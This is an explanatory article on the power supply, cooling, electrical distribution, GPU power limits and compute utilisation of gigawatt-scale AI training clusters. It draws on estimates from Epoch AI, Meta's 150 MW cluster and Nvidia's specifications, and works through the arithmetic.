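# Power and infrastructure limits on gigawatt-scale AI training: utilisation, fault tolerance, grid supply and governance

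## What a gigawatt training cluster is

Large AI models acquire their abilities through training, in which computers run enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a model and gradually adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Training the most capable models takes months on a hundred thousand or more specialised chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first sold for video games and now sells mainly for AI. The chips have to exchange results continually, so companies put them close together. By 2026 the largest sites could draw about a gigawatt (a billion watts), roughly the average power consumption of Seattle.

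A gigawatt training cluster is a site that can draw a gigawatt of power and whose chips a company can join into one machine for training. How fast training runs can grow depends partly on how quickly companies can bring power to such sites, and partly on how much of that power goes to useful computation. Some of it goes to cooling, and some is wasted when chips sit idle or repeat work after a failure. The name also obscures an important difference between the power a site can draw and the power one training run uses. Gigawatt sites exist, but public evidence does not yet show a training run that uses a gigawatt.

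### Racks, buildings and cooling

Most of the public figures about these sites come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing resources behind AI. Its *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the basic unit as a server rack a little over two metres tall with a footprint of about half a square metre. One current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data centre.

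Air cannot carry that much heat away, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat. A substation brings in power from the grid, and rows of generators, usually diesel, stand by in case the main supply fails. A gigawatt site has several thousand racks, spread over several buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are near each other (within 10 km, as a rule of thumb), whether or not a network joins them, so a large campus may not work as a single computer.

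### Power, energy and overhead

Power is the rate at which energy is used, so a site that draws one gigawatt for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of energy. The Seattle comparison relies on the same relationship. The city uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of about one gigawatt.

A training run can be measured by the power it draws or by the total energy it uses. Epoch AI estimated the energy used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), starting from 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which draws at most 700 watts. Epoch multiplied by 2.03 for the servers and network around the chips, by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, and by 0.75 because average draw during training is below the peak. The result is about 310 GWh, which a site drawing a steady gigawatt would use in 13 days.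 The chip-hours are the least certain input because they rest on xAI's public statements, which Epoch calls vague.

The factor of 1.2 is a power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total facility power divided by IT power. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and other building loads. At a PUE of 1.2, a site with 1,000 megawatts (MW) of IT power needs 1,200 MW in total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes peak PUE, the ratio of total facility capacity to IT capacity, from the more familiar average PUE over a period of operation. Peak PUE is usually somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a site. Google's average PUE across its data centres was 1.09 in 2025.

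An announced "gigawatt" can refer to total facility power or to IT power alone. If it refers to total facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 leaves only about 710 MW for computing. For example, the developer Crusoe planned 1.2 gigawatts for the campus it built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, while Epoch's November 2026 estimate of the campus's IT power is 824 MW. Most of the gap is probably overhead.

### The largest sites

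Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts three sites well ahead of the rest. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, is the largest, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and then Abilene. The table adds each site's computing capacity and the range implied by Epoch's stated error.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Range at a factor of 1.4 (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
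|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 740–1,450 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 680–1,320 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Abilene | 824 | 590–1,150 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

Epoch judges that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The order of the three sites is therefore uncertain, since New Carlisle's figure is only 1.26 times Abilene's. It is also uncertain whether any site had passed a gigawatt of IT power by November. Ranking the sites by total power instead would swap first and second place, because at Epoch's default ratios New Carlisle would need about 1,240 MW and Colossus 2 about 1,320 MW.

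The error comes from how Epoch gets its numbers. Where it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other IT equipment. Often it does not, so it counts the cooling units and their fans in satellite images and estimates power from the heat they could remove. When Epoch could check this second method against other evidence, its results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. The serious errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size.

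All of these figures are capacities. Average consumption at such sites is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. The figures also go out of date quickly, because the record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024.

### Computing capacity and the meaning of exascale

New Carlisle has the most power in the table but the least computing capacity, because of its hardware. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, while Colossus 2 and Abilene run recent Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. On Epoch's figures, each megawatt at Abilene supports over 50% more computing than a megawatt at New Carlisle. This comparison is more reliable than the power ranking but not independent of it, because where Epoch infers the number of chips from a site's power, any error in the power figure carries over into the computing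 figure.

Epoch compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100, the chip that dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024. Performance is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The peak depends on how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. An H100 reaches 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and about half that in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch uses the 8-bit figure as its standard because it believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit arithmetic.

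"Exascale" means 10^18 FLOP/s. A million H100-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each have a combined peak of

10^6 × 10^15 = 10^21 FLOP/s,

a thousand times exascale, and twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. Colossus 2 and Abilene are both sites of this size. The comparison with scientific supercomputers needs some care, because their exascale ratings refer to 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more demanding. Format also matters when comparing AI clusters with each other. Epoch AI reckons that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 older Nvidia A100 chips at about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, or 7.5 × 10^18 in total, and that Abilene has more than 250 times as much. But the A100 figure is a 16-bit rate and the Abilene figure an 8-bit one. Like for like, the ratio is nearer 130.

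### One training step

A building full of chips becomes a training cluster when the chips work together to train a model. In each training step, the model processes a batch of data, often millions of words, and a formula measures how wrong its predictions were. The chips then work backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the error, and the next step begins.

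No single chip can hold a frontier model. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including the gradient and the running averages that the update rule uses, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so at least 200 of them must share one copy of the model. Such a group is called a replica, and a large run uses many replicas at once, each training on its own share of the data.

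Each replica computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, and these gradients differ. The replicas reconcile them through an operation called all-reduce, which sums the gradients of all participants and gives each the result. In the simplest case the update of a parameter w across N replicas is then

new w = old w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

where g₁ to g_N are the replicas' gradients for that parameter and η is a small number, the learning rate. Suppose three replicas compute 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. All-reduce gives each of them the sum, 1.5. Each divides by three and, with a learning rate of 0.01, lowers the parameter by 0.005. Because all replicas started with the same parameters and made the same change, their copies stay identical.

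This is synchronous training: all chips must finish each step before any can start the next. It keeps the mathematics clean, since every gradient refers to the current version of the model, but it ties the whole cluster to its slowest member:

step time = time of the slowest replica + communication time not hidden behind computing.

If 399 replicas finish computing in 10 seconds and one needs 12, the step takes at least 12 seconds, and the other 399 idle for a sixth of it. If one replica stops, an ordinary synchronous run stops too.

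Engineers divide the work in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives each copy of the model a different part of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits the large matrix multiplications inside each layer across several chips. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different groups of chips, which pass intermediate results from one group to the next. Expert parallelism spreads the specialised sub-networks, or "experts", that some models contain over different chips. Each piece of data travels only to the few experts that process it.

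For example, 8-way tensor parallelism combined with 32 pipeline stages makes a replica of 256 chips, and 400 such replicas make a cluster of 102,400. Tensor and expert parallelism require chips to exchange data within layers many times in each step, so engineers try to keep this traffic inside a rack, where the links are fastest. The all-reduce between replicas happens about once per step and can cross the slower network between racks.

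The run also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume training from a given step. It contains the parameters, the update rule's running averages and the run's position in the training data. After a failure, the cluster loads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps that came after it.

### What one run draws

Most data centres serve many users and run many jobs at the same time. Epoch AI, working with the electricity research institute EPRI, found that AI's power use is split about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three tenants at the Colossus 2 data centre: SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

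Individual training runs draw much less power than the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates about 5 MW for GPT-3 in 2020, 19 MW for GPT-4 in 2023 and 110 MW for xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. These figures include cooling, so they can be compared with a site's total facility power. Grok 3 used less than a tenth of what New Carlisle can now draw. The record in Epoch's database had barely changed by August 2026, when Dror Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which plots the running maximum, still showed it at over 100 MW, about twenty times the figure for GPT-3. Grok 4 probably drew a similar amount. Its 246 million chip-hours on about 100,000 H100s would take a little over 100 days, and 310 GWh over that time is an average of about 126 MW.

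OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is very likely larger. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site, in its largest run to date. In a post covered by The Next Web (2026), Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang identified them as Grace Blackwell chips in 72-GPU racks. Nvidia rates each of those GPUs at up to 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the IT equipment. That makes about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, or 210 MW of IT power for 100,000 GPUs, a quarter of the Abilene site's present capacity. The run may have used well over 100,000 GPUs, but it was limited by the size of the site. Epoch AI put Abilene at about 510,000 H100-equivalents in late May, which is half its November size and corresponds to roughly 410 MW of IT power. Even a run on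 every chip there at that point would have used far less than a gigawatt.

One published claim of a training run drawing about a gigawatt comes from R&D World, which relayed rumours that xAI was training Grok 5 on more than 200,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 for release in early 2026. These figures are inconsistent, because a gigawatt across 200,000 GPUs is 5 kilowatts each, while about 3 would cover a Blackwell GPU and its share of servers, network and cooling. The site also lacked that much power at the time. Epoch's timeline gives Colossus 2 about 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, or around 240 MW of IT power at the site's present efficiency. The gigawatt figure is probably the site's planned capacity rather than the power drawn by the run.

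A larger run could have escaped notice, since companies often keep secret who uses a given data centre and how much of it they use. But the hardware for a gigawatt run is nearly available. Huang also mentioned in his post 400,000 GPUs "coming online next". If OpenAI trained one model on all of them, the same arithmetic gives about 840 MW of IT power, or about a gigawatt with cooling at a PUE of 1.2.

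## How a fixed power budget becomes computing capacity

A data centre's grid connection and electrical equipment cap the power it can draw, and enlarging either takes years. Within that cap, the operator decides how many chips to install and how much power to allow each one. The most detailed public account of these decisions is Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 150 MW cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The cluster is part of a planned gigawatt build-out, and its GPUs are from the same Blackwell generation as those at Colossus 2 and Abilene.

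### From the substation to the chip

Electricity arrives at a large site at high voltage, because delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current and so loses less energy in the cables. Chips run at about one volt, and bringing the voltage down takes several steps. Typically, transformers first reduce the utility's supply, for example from 35,000 volts to 415 volts of alternating current (AC). The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries take over if the grid fails, and runs along cables or overhead bars to the racks. Power supplies in each rack convert it to direct current (DC) at 54 volts, and converters near the chips reduce it to about one volt. Each step turns some of the electricity into heat. According to Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*, the efficiency of the whole chain can be less than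 90%.

Meta's site distributes power through a tree of devices, each with its own limit. A main switchboard can carry about 3 MW. It feeds smaller switchboards, which feed power panels of up to 197.5 kW, and each panel supplies a few racks. The site has five buildings with four halls each and three main switchboards per hall, for a total of 60. Meta has historically allowed 2.5 MW of computing equipment per main switchboard, which adds up to the headline figure of 150 MW. That figure is therefore IT power, and at their full rating the switchboards could carry about 180 MW. For this cluster, the planners raised the computing allowance to 2.7 MW per switchboard and left 300 kW for cooling and other mechanical equipment.

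### Where the power goes

Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for only about 40% of an AI data centre's power at peak operation. It multiplies the rated power of the GPUs in a GB200 rack by 1.53 to include everything else in the servers, by 1.14 for other IT equipment and by a peak PUE of 1.4. The product is 2.44, so the GPUs' share is 1/2.44, or 41%. The table below breaks down the rest, and its last column repeats the calculation with the PUE of 1.2 that Epoch assumes for the largest cloud companies.

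| Use | Share at a peak PUE of 1.4 | Share at a peak PUE of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% | 48% |
| Rest of the servers (processors, links, storage) | 22% | 25% |
| Other IT equipment (network switches, management) | 9% | 10% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 29% | 17% |

Epoch worked mostly from Nvidia's specifications and reference designs, so Meta's cluster is a useful check. Meta initially limited each GPU to 960 watts. At that limit, 83,000 GPUs draw 80 MW, or 53% of the site's 150 MW of IT power, compared with the 57% that Epoch's multipliers imply. The network that joins the racks takes another 8 to 9% of the IT power. Meta also has to power storage and the ordinary servers that prepare training data, and a specification for GPU racks leaves these out.

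Nvidia divides the power of a 100 MW site differently, with 20 MW for facility overhead, 10 MW for losses in the racks and 60 MW for the AI workload. The remaining 10 MW represents time lost to failures, restarts and checkpoints. Nvidia's 60% covers the whole AI workload and not just the GPUs, so it is compatible with Epoch's 40%.

Meta's figures of 150 MW for 83,000 GPUs work out to about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power per GPU, so a gigawatt of IT power would supply about 550,000 GPUs in a similar design. If the gigawatt also had to cover cooling, at a PUE of 1.2, it would supply about 460,000. Using the planners' higher allowance of 2.7 MW per switchboard raises the IT power per GPU to 1.95 kilowatts, and a gigawatt of IT power would then supply about 510,000 GPUs. Both per-GPU figures are below the 2.1 kilowatts that Epoch's multiplier gives for the same generation of chip, mainly because Meta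 runs its GPUs below their maximum power.

### Choosing a power limit for each GPU

A GB200 GPU can draw up to 1,200 watts, but the operator can set a lower limit in software. Each GPU then works more slowly, and more of them fit into the same budget. Ardestani and colleagues write the throughput of the whole cluster as

T(p) = N(p) × f(p),

where p is the power limit per GPU, f(p) is the performance of one GPU at that limit and N(p) is the number of GPUs that fit. If g(p) is the power that each GPU takes from the budget, including its share of processors, switches and other equipment, then N(p) is the total budget divided by g(p), and

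T(p) = total budget × f(p) / g(p).

The best GPU power limit is the one that gives the highest performance per watt, counting the power for both the GPU and the other equipment it requires. The best limit is not very low because each additional GPU adds this equipment's power too. In Meta's racks, the other equipment adds over 400 watts per additional GPU, however little power the GPU itself uses.

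Operators must set an approximate power limit 6 to 12 months before a new chip is generally available, because the limit determines how many chips, switches and cooling units they order. Meta therefore simulated large training runs at different limits. The table shows the results relative to a cluster with the limit set at 1,200 watts. The GPU counts are cluster throughput divided by performance per GPU.

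| Power limit per GPU | Performance per GPU | GPUs that fit | Cluster throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 W | 95 | about 115 | 109 |
| 900 W | 88 | about 120 | 106 |

Cutting a GPU's power limit by 200 watts reduces its performance by only 5%, because much of a training step does not depend on the limit. A lower limit slows the clock of the GPU's arithmetic units, which matters for large matrix multiplications because they perform many operations on each byte of data they fetch. Meta found almost no loss of speed in calculations with fewer than about 1,500 operations per byte, since these rarely keep the arithmetic units fully busy. Above that level, speed falls, but by a smaller percentage than power. Other parts of the step wait for data from the GPU's memory or from other GPUs, so a slower arithmetic clock hardly affects them.

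The advantage shrinks once the power limit is low enough to slow the memory too. A GB200 reads its memory at a constant rate between 1,200 and 1,000 watts, but 15% more slowly at 800 watts. Below about 1,000 watts, the arithmetic slows down and eventually the memory does too, while each added GPU still needs its full share of other equipment. Meta put the best limit at around 1,000 watts and provisioned the cluster at 960 watts per GPU, or 80% of the maximum.

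With each GB200 GPU limited to 960 watts, the 150 MW budget could power about 86,000 GPUs, each 2.4 times as fast as an H100. At 1,200 watts it could power 74,000, each 2.5 times as fast, so the lower limit gives about 11% more throughput. Meta installed only 83,000, partly because its network switches have a limited number of ports, and on these rounded figures that reduces the gain to about 8%. The choice of chip affects throughput far more than the choice of power limit. The same budget could have powered 108,000 H100s, but the smaller number of GB200s delivers 1.9 times their combined throughput.

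Meta's performance curve comes from simulation, but measurements on an older chip support its general shape. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at Emerald AI, which develops software for adjusting data centres' power use, capped Nvidia H200 GPUs at between 200 and 700 watts. They did this in 131 training runs on up to 32 GPUs. For each job, they divided the percentage cut in GPU power by the percentage loss of throughput at each cap, then averaged the results. The averages ranged from 1.10 to 2.67, so throughput generally fell by a smaller percentage than power. On the H200, as on the GB200, a cap slows the arithmetic clock before it affects the memory.

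A lower limit is worthwhile only if the ratio is above about 1.4, because GPUs take only about 70% of the power of one of Meta's racks. Cutting GPU power by 10% therefore frees 7% of the rack's power, so throughput must fall by less than 7%. In the H200 measurements, the median ratio was 1.43 for pretraining mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and 1.27 for dense models, which use all of them. These medians include very deep caps, whereas Meta's cut from 1,200 to 1,000 watts has a ratio of 3.3. Modest cuts are probably worthwhile for most models, but the best limit depends on the model, and Meta planned its cluster around mixture-of-experts models.

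### Uneven switchboards and hot weather

The formula for T(p) treats the site's power as one pool, but the main switchboards divide it into 60. Racks for GPUs, networking, storage and cooling draw different amounts of power, and floor space and cable routes restrict where each can go, so some switchboards are loaded closer to their limits than others. The switchboards had about 160 kilowatts to spare on average, or roughly 100 watts per GPU, but 13% had less than 50 kilowatts.

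A synchronous run moves at the pace of its slowest chips, so the switchboard with the least spare power limits the whole job. If 59 switchboards could give each of their GPUs another 100 watts and the last could give nothing, raising the limits on the 59 would not speed up a job that spans the whole site. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this imbalance leaves 5 to 10% of the cluster's power unused. Meta can relieve the fullest switchboards by moving racks of supporting equipment elsewhere, but moving GPU racks would mean re-laying much of the optical fibre between them and disrupting the cluster. The panels further down the tree are a smaller problem because they have an average of 26 kilowatts to spare, or over 200 watts per GPU.

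Hot weather reduces the power available for computing, since cooling draws on the same main switchboards. In the summer of 2025, cooling on one switchboard briefly needed more power than the planners had allowed. If cooling took 400 kilowatts instead of the planned 300 on a fully loaded switchboard, each of that switchboard's roughly 1,400 GPUs would have to run on about 70 watts less. Those GPUs would then slow down any job spread over the whole site, even if every other switchboard had power to spare.

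### Adjusting the limits of a running cluster

Meta recovered some of the unused power by measuring consumption more accurately. The power supplies in its racks report their own consumption, but the readings are consistently too high. Engineers compared these readings with an oscilloscope and with sensors on the power panels, and found that the 70th percentile of each minute's readings matched the panel sensors much better than the maximum did. With this correction, a typical GB200 rack stayed within its power budget at a limit of 1,020 watts per GPU instead of 960, which improved performance by 2 to 3%.

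A program called Dimmer recovered a little more. It records the power through each distribution device every second and averages it over seven seconds. When the average approaches 97% of the device's limit, Dimmer lowers the power limits of the GPUs that the device supplies. A delay of several seconds is safe because circuit breakers tolerate short overloads. A main switchboard can carry 20% more than its rating for about 45 seconds before its breaker trips. Meta can now run closer to the limits of its equipment, because an overshoot slows the run slightly instead of cutting the power and ending it. A server that loses contact with Dimmer returns to a power limit that is safe for the whole site.

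Dimmer spreads each power reduction over many GPUs to avoid slowing a few of them severely. Suppose a switchboard supplies 1,000 GPUs, all working on one training run, and has to shed 10 kilowatts. Taking 10 watts from each GPU slows the run by less than 1%. Taking 100 watts from each of 100 GPUs saves the same power but slows those GPUs, and therefore the whole run, by several per cent. When a device supplies several jobs, Dimmer looks up their sizes and tries to spare the largest, since slowing part of a large job leaves the most GPUs waiting elsewhere.

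In a test, engineers lowered one device's power limit by 22% and ran a demanding, high-priority job on some of its servers for one minute. Dimmer lowered the power caps on GPUs running low-priority jobs to the minimum, which cut the average power of those servers by about 7%. The caps stayed in place for six minutes after the demanding job ended, so the system gives up some performance for safety.

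Meta attributes throughput gains of about 10% to provisioning for a lower limit, 2% to raising that limit after installation and 2% to Dimmer, for a total of about 14% from the same power. The 10% is the least certain because it is based on a comparison with a 1,200-watt cluster that Meta never built.

Nvidia projects a much larger gain, up to 40% more GPUs within a fixed budget, from its own combination of power planning and runtime control, but it tested the system on inference. In those tests, it could reduce the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts without losing throughput. Nvidia's baseline also reserves enough power for every rack to reach its maximum at once. Meta had already dropped that assumption and planned on about 49 kilowatts for a rack of 36 GPUs whose components add up to 56 kilowatts. Training leaves less unused power to reclaim because it keeps nearly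 all the chips busy at the same time. Nvidia expects sites that begin with mostly training to install fewer racks at first.

### Cooling, denser racks and 800 volts

Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) note in *From Grid to Chip* that cooling can take 10 to 20% of a data centre's power. Any power not needed for cooling can go to chips. Nvidia gives a PUE of 1.25 for its Blackwell systems and 1.1 for the next generation, Vera Rubin. On those figures, a site with 1 GW in total would have 800 MW of IT power with Blackwell and 909 MW with Vera Rubin, 14% more.

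Vera Rubin racks can take in coolant at 45°C. For much of the year, outside air is cool enough to bring the coolant to that temperature without chillers, which use a lot of electricity. The saving depends on the climate. Nvidia says a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year and chillers on the hottest days. An operator who uses a site's average PUE to decide how many chips its power supply can support will have to slow them down on the hottest days, when cooling uses more power.

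Liquid cooling also affects how many racks fit in a building. Meta built its cluster in conventional air-cooled data centres, so each rack of 36 GPUs needs two more racks of equipment to transfer heat from its coolant to the air. These cooling racks add only about 3% to the servers' power but take up two thirds of the rack positions in each GPU group. A building with its own liquid-cooling system can use most of that space for computing.

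Companies pack GPUs so densely mainly to make them work faster together. The fastest links between GPUs are copper cables, which work only over short distances, so a larger group of linked GPUs has to fit into a small space. From Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell, power consumption per GPU rose by 75%, but the power density of a rack rose 3.4-fold because Nvidia put 72 GPUs into one linked group.

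This growth is reaching the limits of 54-volt distribution inside the rack. A rack drawing a megawatt at that voltage would need more than 18,000 amps, against 1,250 at 800 volts. According to Nvidia, the 54-volt power supplies alone would fill the rack. Huntington and Tu, in *800 VDC Architecture*, set out Nvidia's plan for increasing the power per rack. Successive 54-volt designs raise the limit from 145 to 330 and then 570 kilowatts, and later racks will distribute power internally at 800 volts DC. In the meantime, separate cabinets can convert AC to 800 volts DC for neighbouring racks, letting operators use the new equipment in existing buildings. Nvidia scheduled these cabinets for production in the third quarter of 2026.

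The change to 800 volts will do more to enlarge linked groups than to raise the number of chips per megawatt. It removes some conversion steps between the grid and the chip, which Nvidia expects to improve end-to-end efficiency by up to 5%. At a site with 550,000 GPUs, that would free enough power for at most about 28,000 more.

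## Utilisation: how much of the peak capacity trains the model

Fitting more GPUs into a power budget raises a cluster's peak rate, but no training run computes at that peak. Most utilisation figures published in 2025 and 2026 are between 15 and 45% of peak. Utilisation varies between runs by far more than the roughly 14% that Meta gained by adjusting power limits.

The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which Google researchers introduced in 2022. It compares a run's actual speed with the speed the same chips would reach if they did nothing but the model's arithmetic at their peak rate. The speed is a number of tokens per second, where tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes:

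MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip).

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. Running the token through the model takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradient takes about four more. The formula leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that attention takes about 12 × layers × model width × sequence length operations per token, which is small for short texts and large for long ones.

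### A worked example

The AI company Reflection published enough detail for the calculation in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, the successor to the GB200. Pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of text, took 21.9 days. The run made lasting progress for 77% of that time, or 1.46 million seconds, so it processed 16.3 million tokens per second. Reflection takes 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s as each GPU's 16-bit peak, which gives

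MFU = (6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 16.3 × 10^6) / (6,144 × 2.25 × 10^15) = (2.29 × 10^18) / (1.38 × 10^19) ≈ 17%.

Reflection reports 18% utilisation averaged over all the steps it ran, and 21% at a steady pace. The first figure is lower because the cluster regained speed slowly after each restart, typically taking 50 minutes to reach 95% of its steady pace. The remaining gap between 17% and 18% is probably due to rounding and bookkeeping.

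### Similar names for different things

Hardware FLOP utilisation also divides operations per second by the peak, but it counts every operation the chip performs. To save memory, many runs discard intermediate results and recompute them for the gradient. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from 6 operations per parameter to 8, so a run with an MFU of 30% has a hardware utilisation of 40%. Nvidia (2026) points out that the hardware figure can therefore rise without any gain in training speed.

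The "GPU utilisation" in standard monitoring tools is a much weaker measure. It is the share of time the chip is running any program, even one that is only waiting for data from another GPU, so it can be 100% while the chip's arithmetic units do almost nothing.

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress that is kept. MFU measures how fast the run goes while it is running. Beam had an MFU of 18% and an effective training time of 77%.

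Companies calculate MFU from their own count of operations, which is easy to get wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared MFU with an estimate from counters inside Nvidia's chips. The estimate multiplies the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units were active by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. Across 608 training jobs on H100s, both methods gave an average of 25%. But for one 288-GPU job, the reported MFU was 54% and the counter-based estimate was 26%, because the software had assumed that the model's experts worked on larger matrices than they did. Correcting the count lowered the job's MFU to 18%.

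The clock ratio also shows that even perfect software can't reach 100% MFU. During one long series of large matrix multiplications, limits on power and heat held an H100's average clock speed to 1,352 MHz, while Nvidia's rated peak assumes 1,830 MHz. The lower clock speed alone caps the chip at about 74% of its peak. A lower power limit, like the one Meta chose, reduces the cap further, so a site can raise its total output while its MFU falls.

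### Where the time goes

Some of the missing capacity goes to communication that the chips cannot overlap with computing. Suppose a training step has 10 seconds of computing and a 3-second all-reduce that runs entirely during the computing. Spreading the same batch over four times as many replicas cuts the computing to 2.5 seconds, but each chip still exchanges about as much gradient data as before, so the step takes at least 3 seconds.

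Mixture-of-experts models add a second kind of traffic, since every token has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. Each GPU sends roughly

tokens on the GPU × experts per token × numbers per token

in each direction. This volume falls in step with the computing when a GPU receives fewer tokens, so adding replicas hardly changes its share of the time. The speed of the links matters much more. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report by Nvidia on its training software, puts this exchange at up to 60% of training time for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 when the experts span several servers and engineers have not optimised the traffic. Keeping the experts inside a 72-GPU rack removes most of the delay. On older servers with eight GPUs each, software has to do more of the work. ByteDance's *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reached up to 1.88 times the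 MFU of Nvidia's open-source software on 1,440 GPUs of the H100's generation, mainly through better communication.

Overlapping communication with computation also uses some of each GPU's processors. Reflection found that one routine in Beam's training left too few of them free to exchange data. Replacing that routine shortened the training step by 10%.

Pipeline parallelism leaves GPUs idle at the start and end of each step. The last group of layers has nothing to do until the first piece of the batch has passed through all the earlier groups, and the early groups later wait for gradients to come back. With p stages and m pieces, the idle share in a simple schedule is

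(p − 1) / (m + p − 1).

Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 test on 1,024 H100s shows how quickly this grows at a fixed batch size. The batch contained 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the cluster was divided into 64 pipelines of 16 GPUs, each with eight stages. The first row of the table describes that layout, and the other rows extend it to larger clusters.

| GPUs | Pipelines | Sequences per pipeline | Idle share |
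|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 | 128 | 5% |
| 4,096 | 256 | 32 | 18% |
| 16,384 | 1,024 | 8 | 47% |
| 131,072 | 8,192 | 1 | 88% |

Increasing the number of GPUs 16-fold, from 1,024 to 16,384, would make the run about 9 times faster. In practice, Nvidia gave each GPU four small groups of layers instead of one large one, which cuts the idle time to about a quarter but requires more communication. The idle share still rises as each pipeline has fewer sequences to process.

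Time is also lost inside each chip. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations in training BERT, an older language model, but only 61% of the running time. The rest of the time went to steps such as normalisation, which are limited by memory speed because they do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. Mixture-of-experts models lose more time this way because they replace large matrices with many small ones. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the time for Meta's dense Llama 3 405B and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. On the GB200, the processor that issues instructions to the GPU can also become the bottleneck, since the GPU finishes each small task before the next instruction arrives. Adding replicas does not change these losses at first, because each GPU handles fewer pieces of the same size. Once there are no more sequences to share out, engineers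 have to split the matrices or sequences into smaller parts, and the chips do fewer operations for each byte they fetch.

Experts rarely receive equal numbers of tokens, so the GPUs that share a layer wait for the busiest one. At a fixed batch size, each pipeline in a larger cluster processes fewer pieces of the batch per step, so uneven loads have less chance to average out, and the slowest pipeline delays all the others. Nvidia's benchmarks avoid this loss by forcing an equal split of tokens among experts, which real training cannot fully do.

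### Slow workers

*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang et al., 2025) estimates how much slow workers delayed 3,079 pretraining jobs that ran at ByteDance in early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. It uses recorded timings to simulate how long each job would have taken if equivalent operations had all taken the same time. Slow workers lengthened 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10%, and the worst-affected jobs wasted 45% of their resources.

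Faulty machines were seldom the cause. More often, one pipeline stage had more work than the rest, or some parts of the batch contained longer texts, which need more attention computation. Automatic garbage collection also paused workers at different times. Reflection fixed this by turning off automatic collection and running it on all workers at once every 50 steps.

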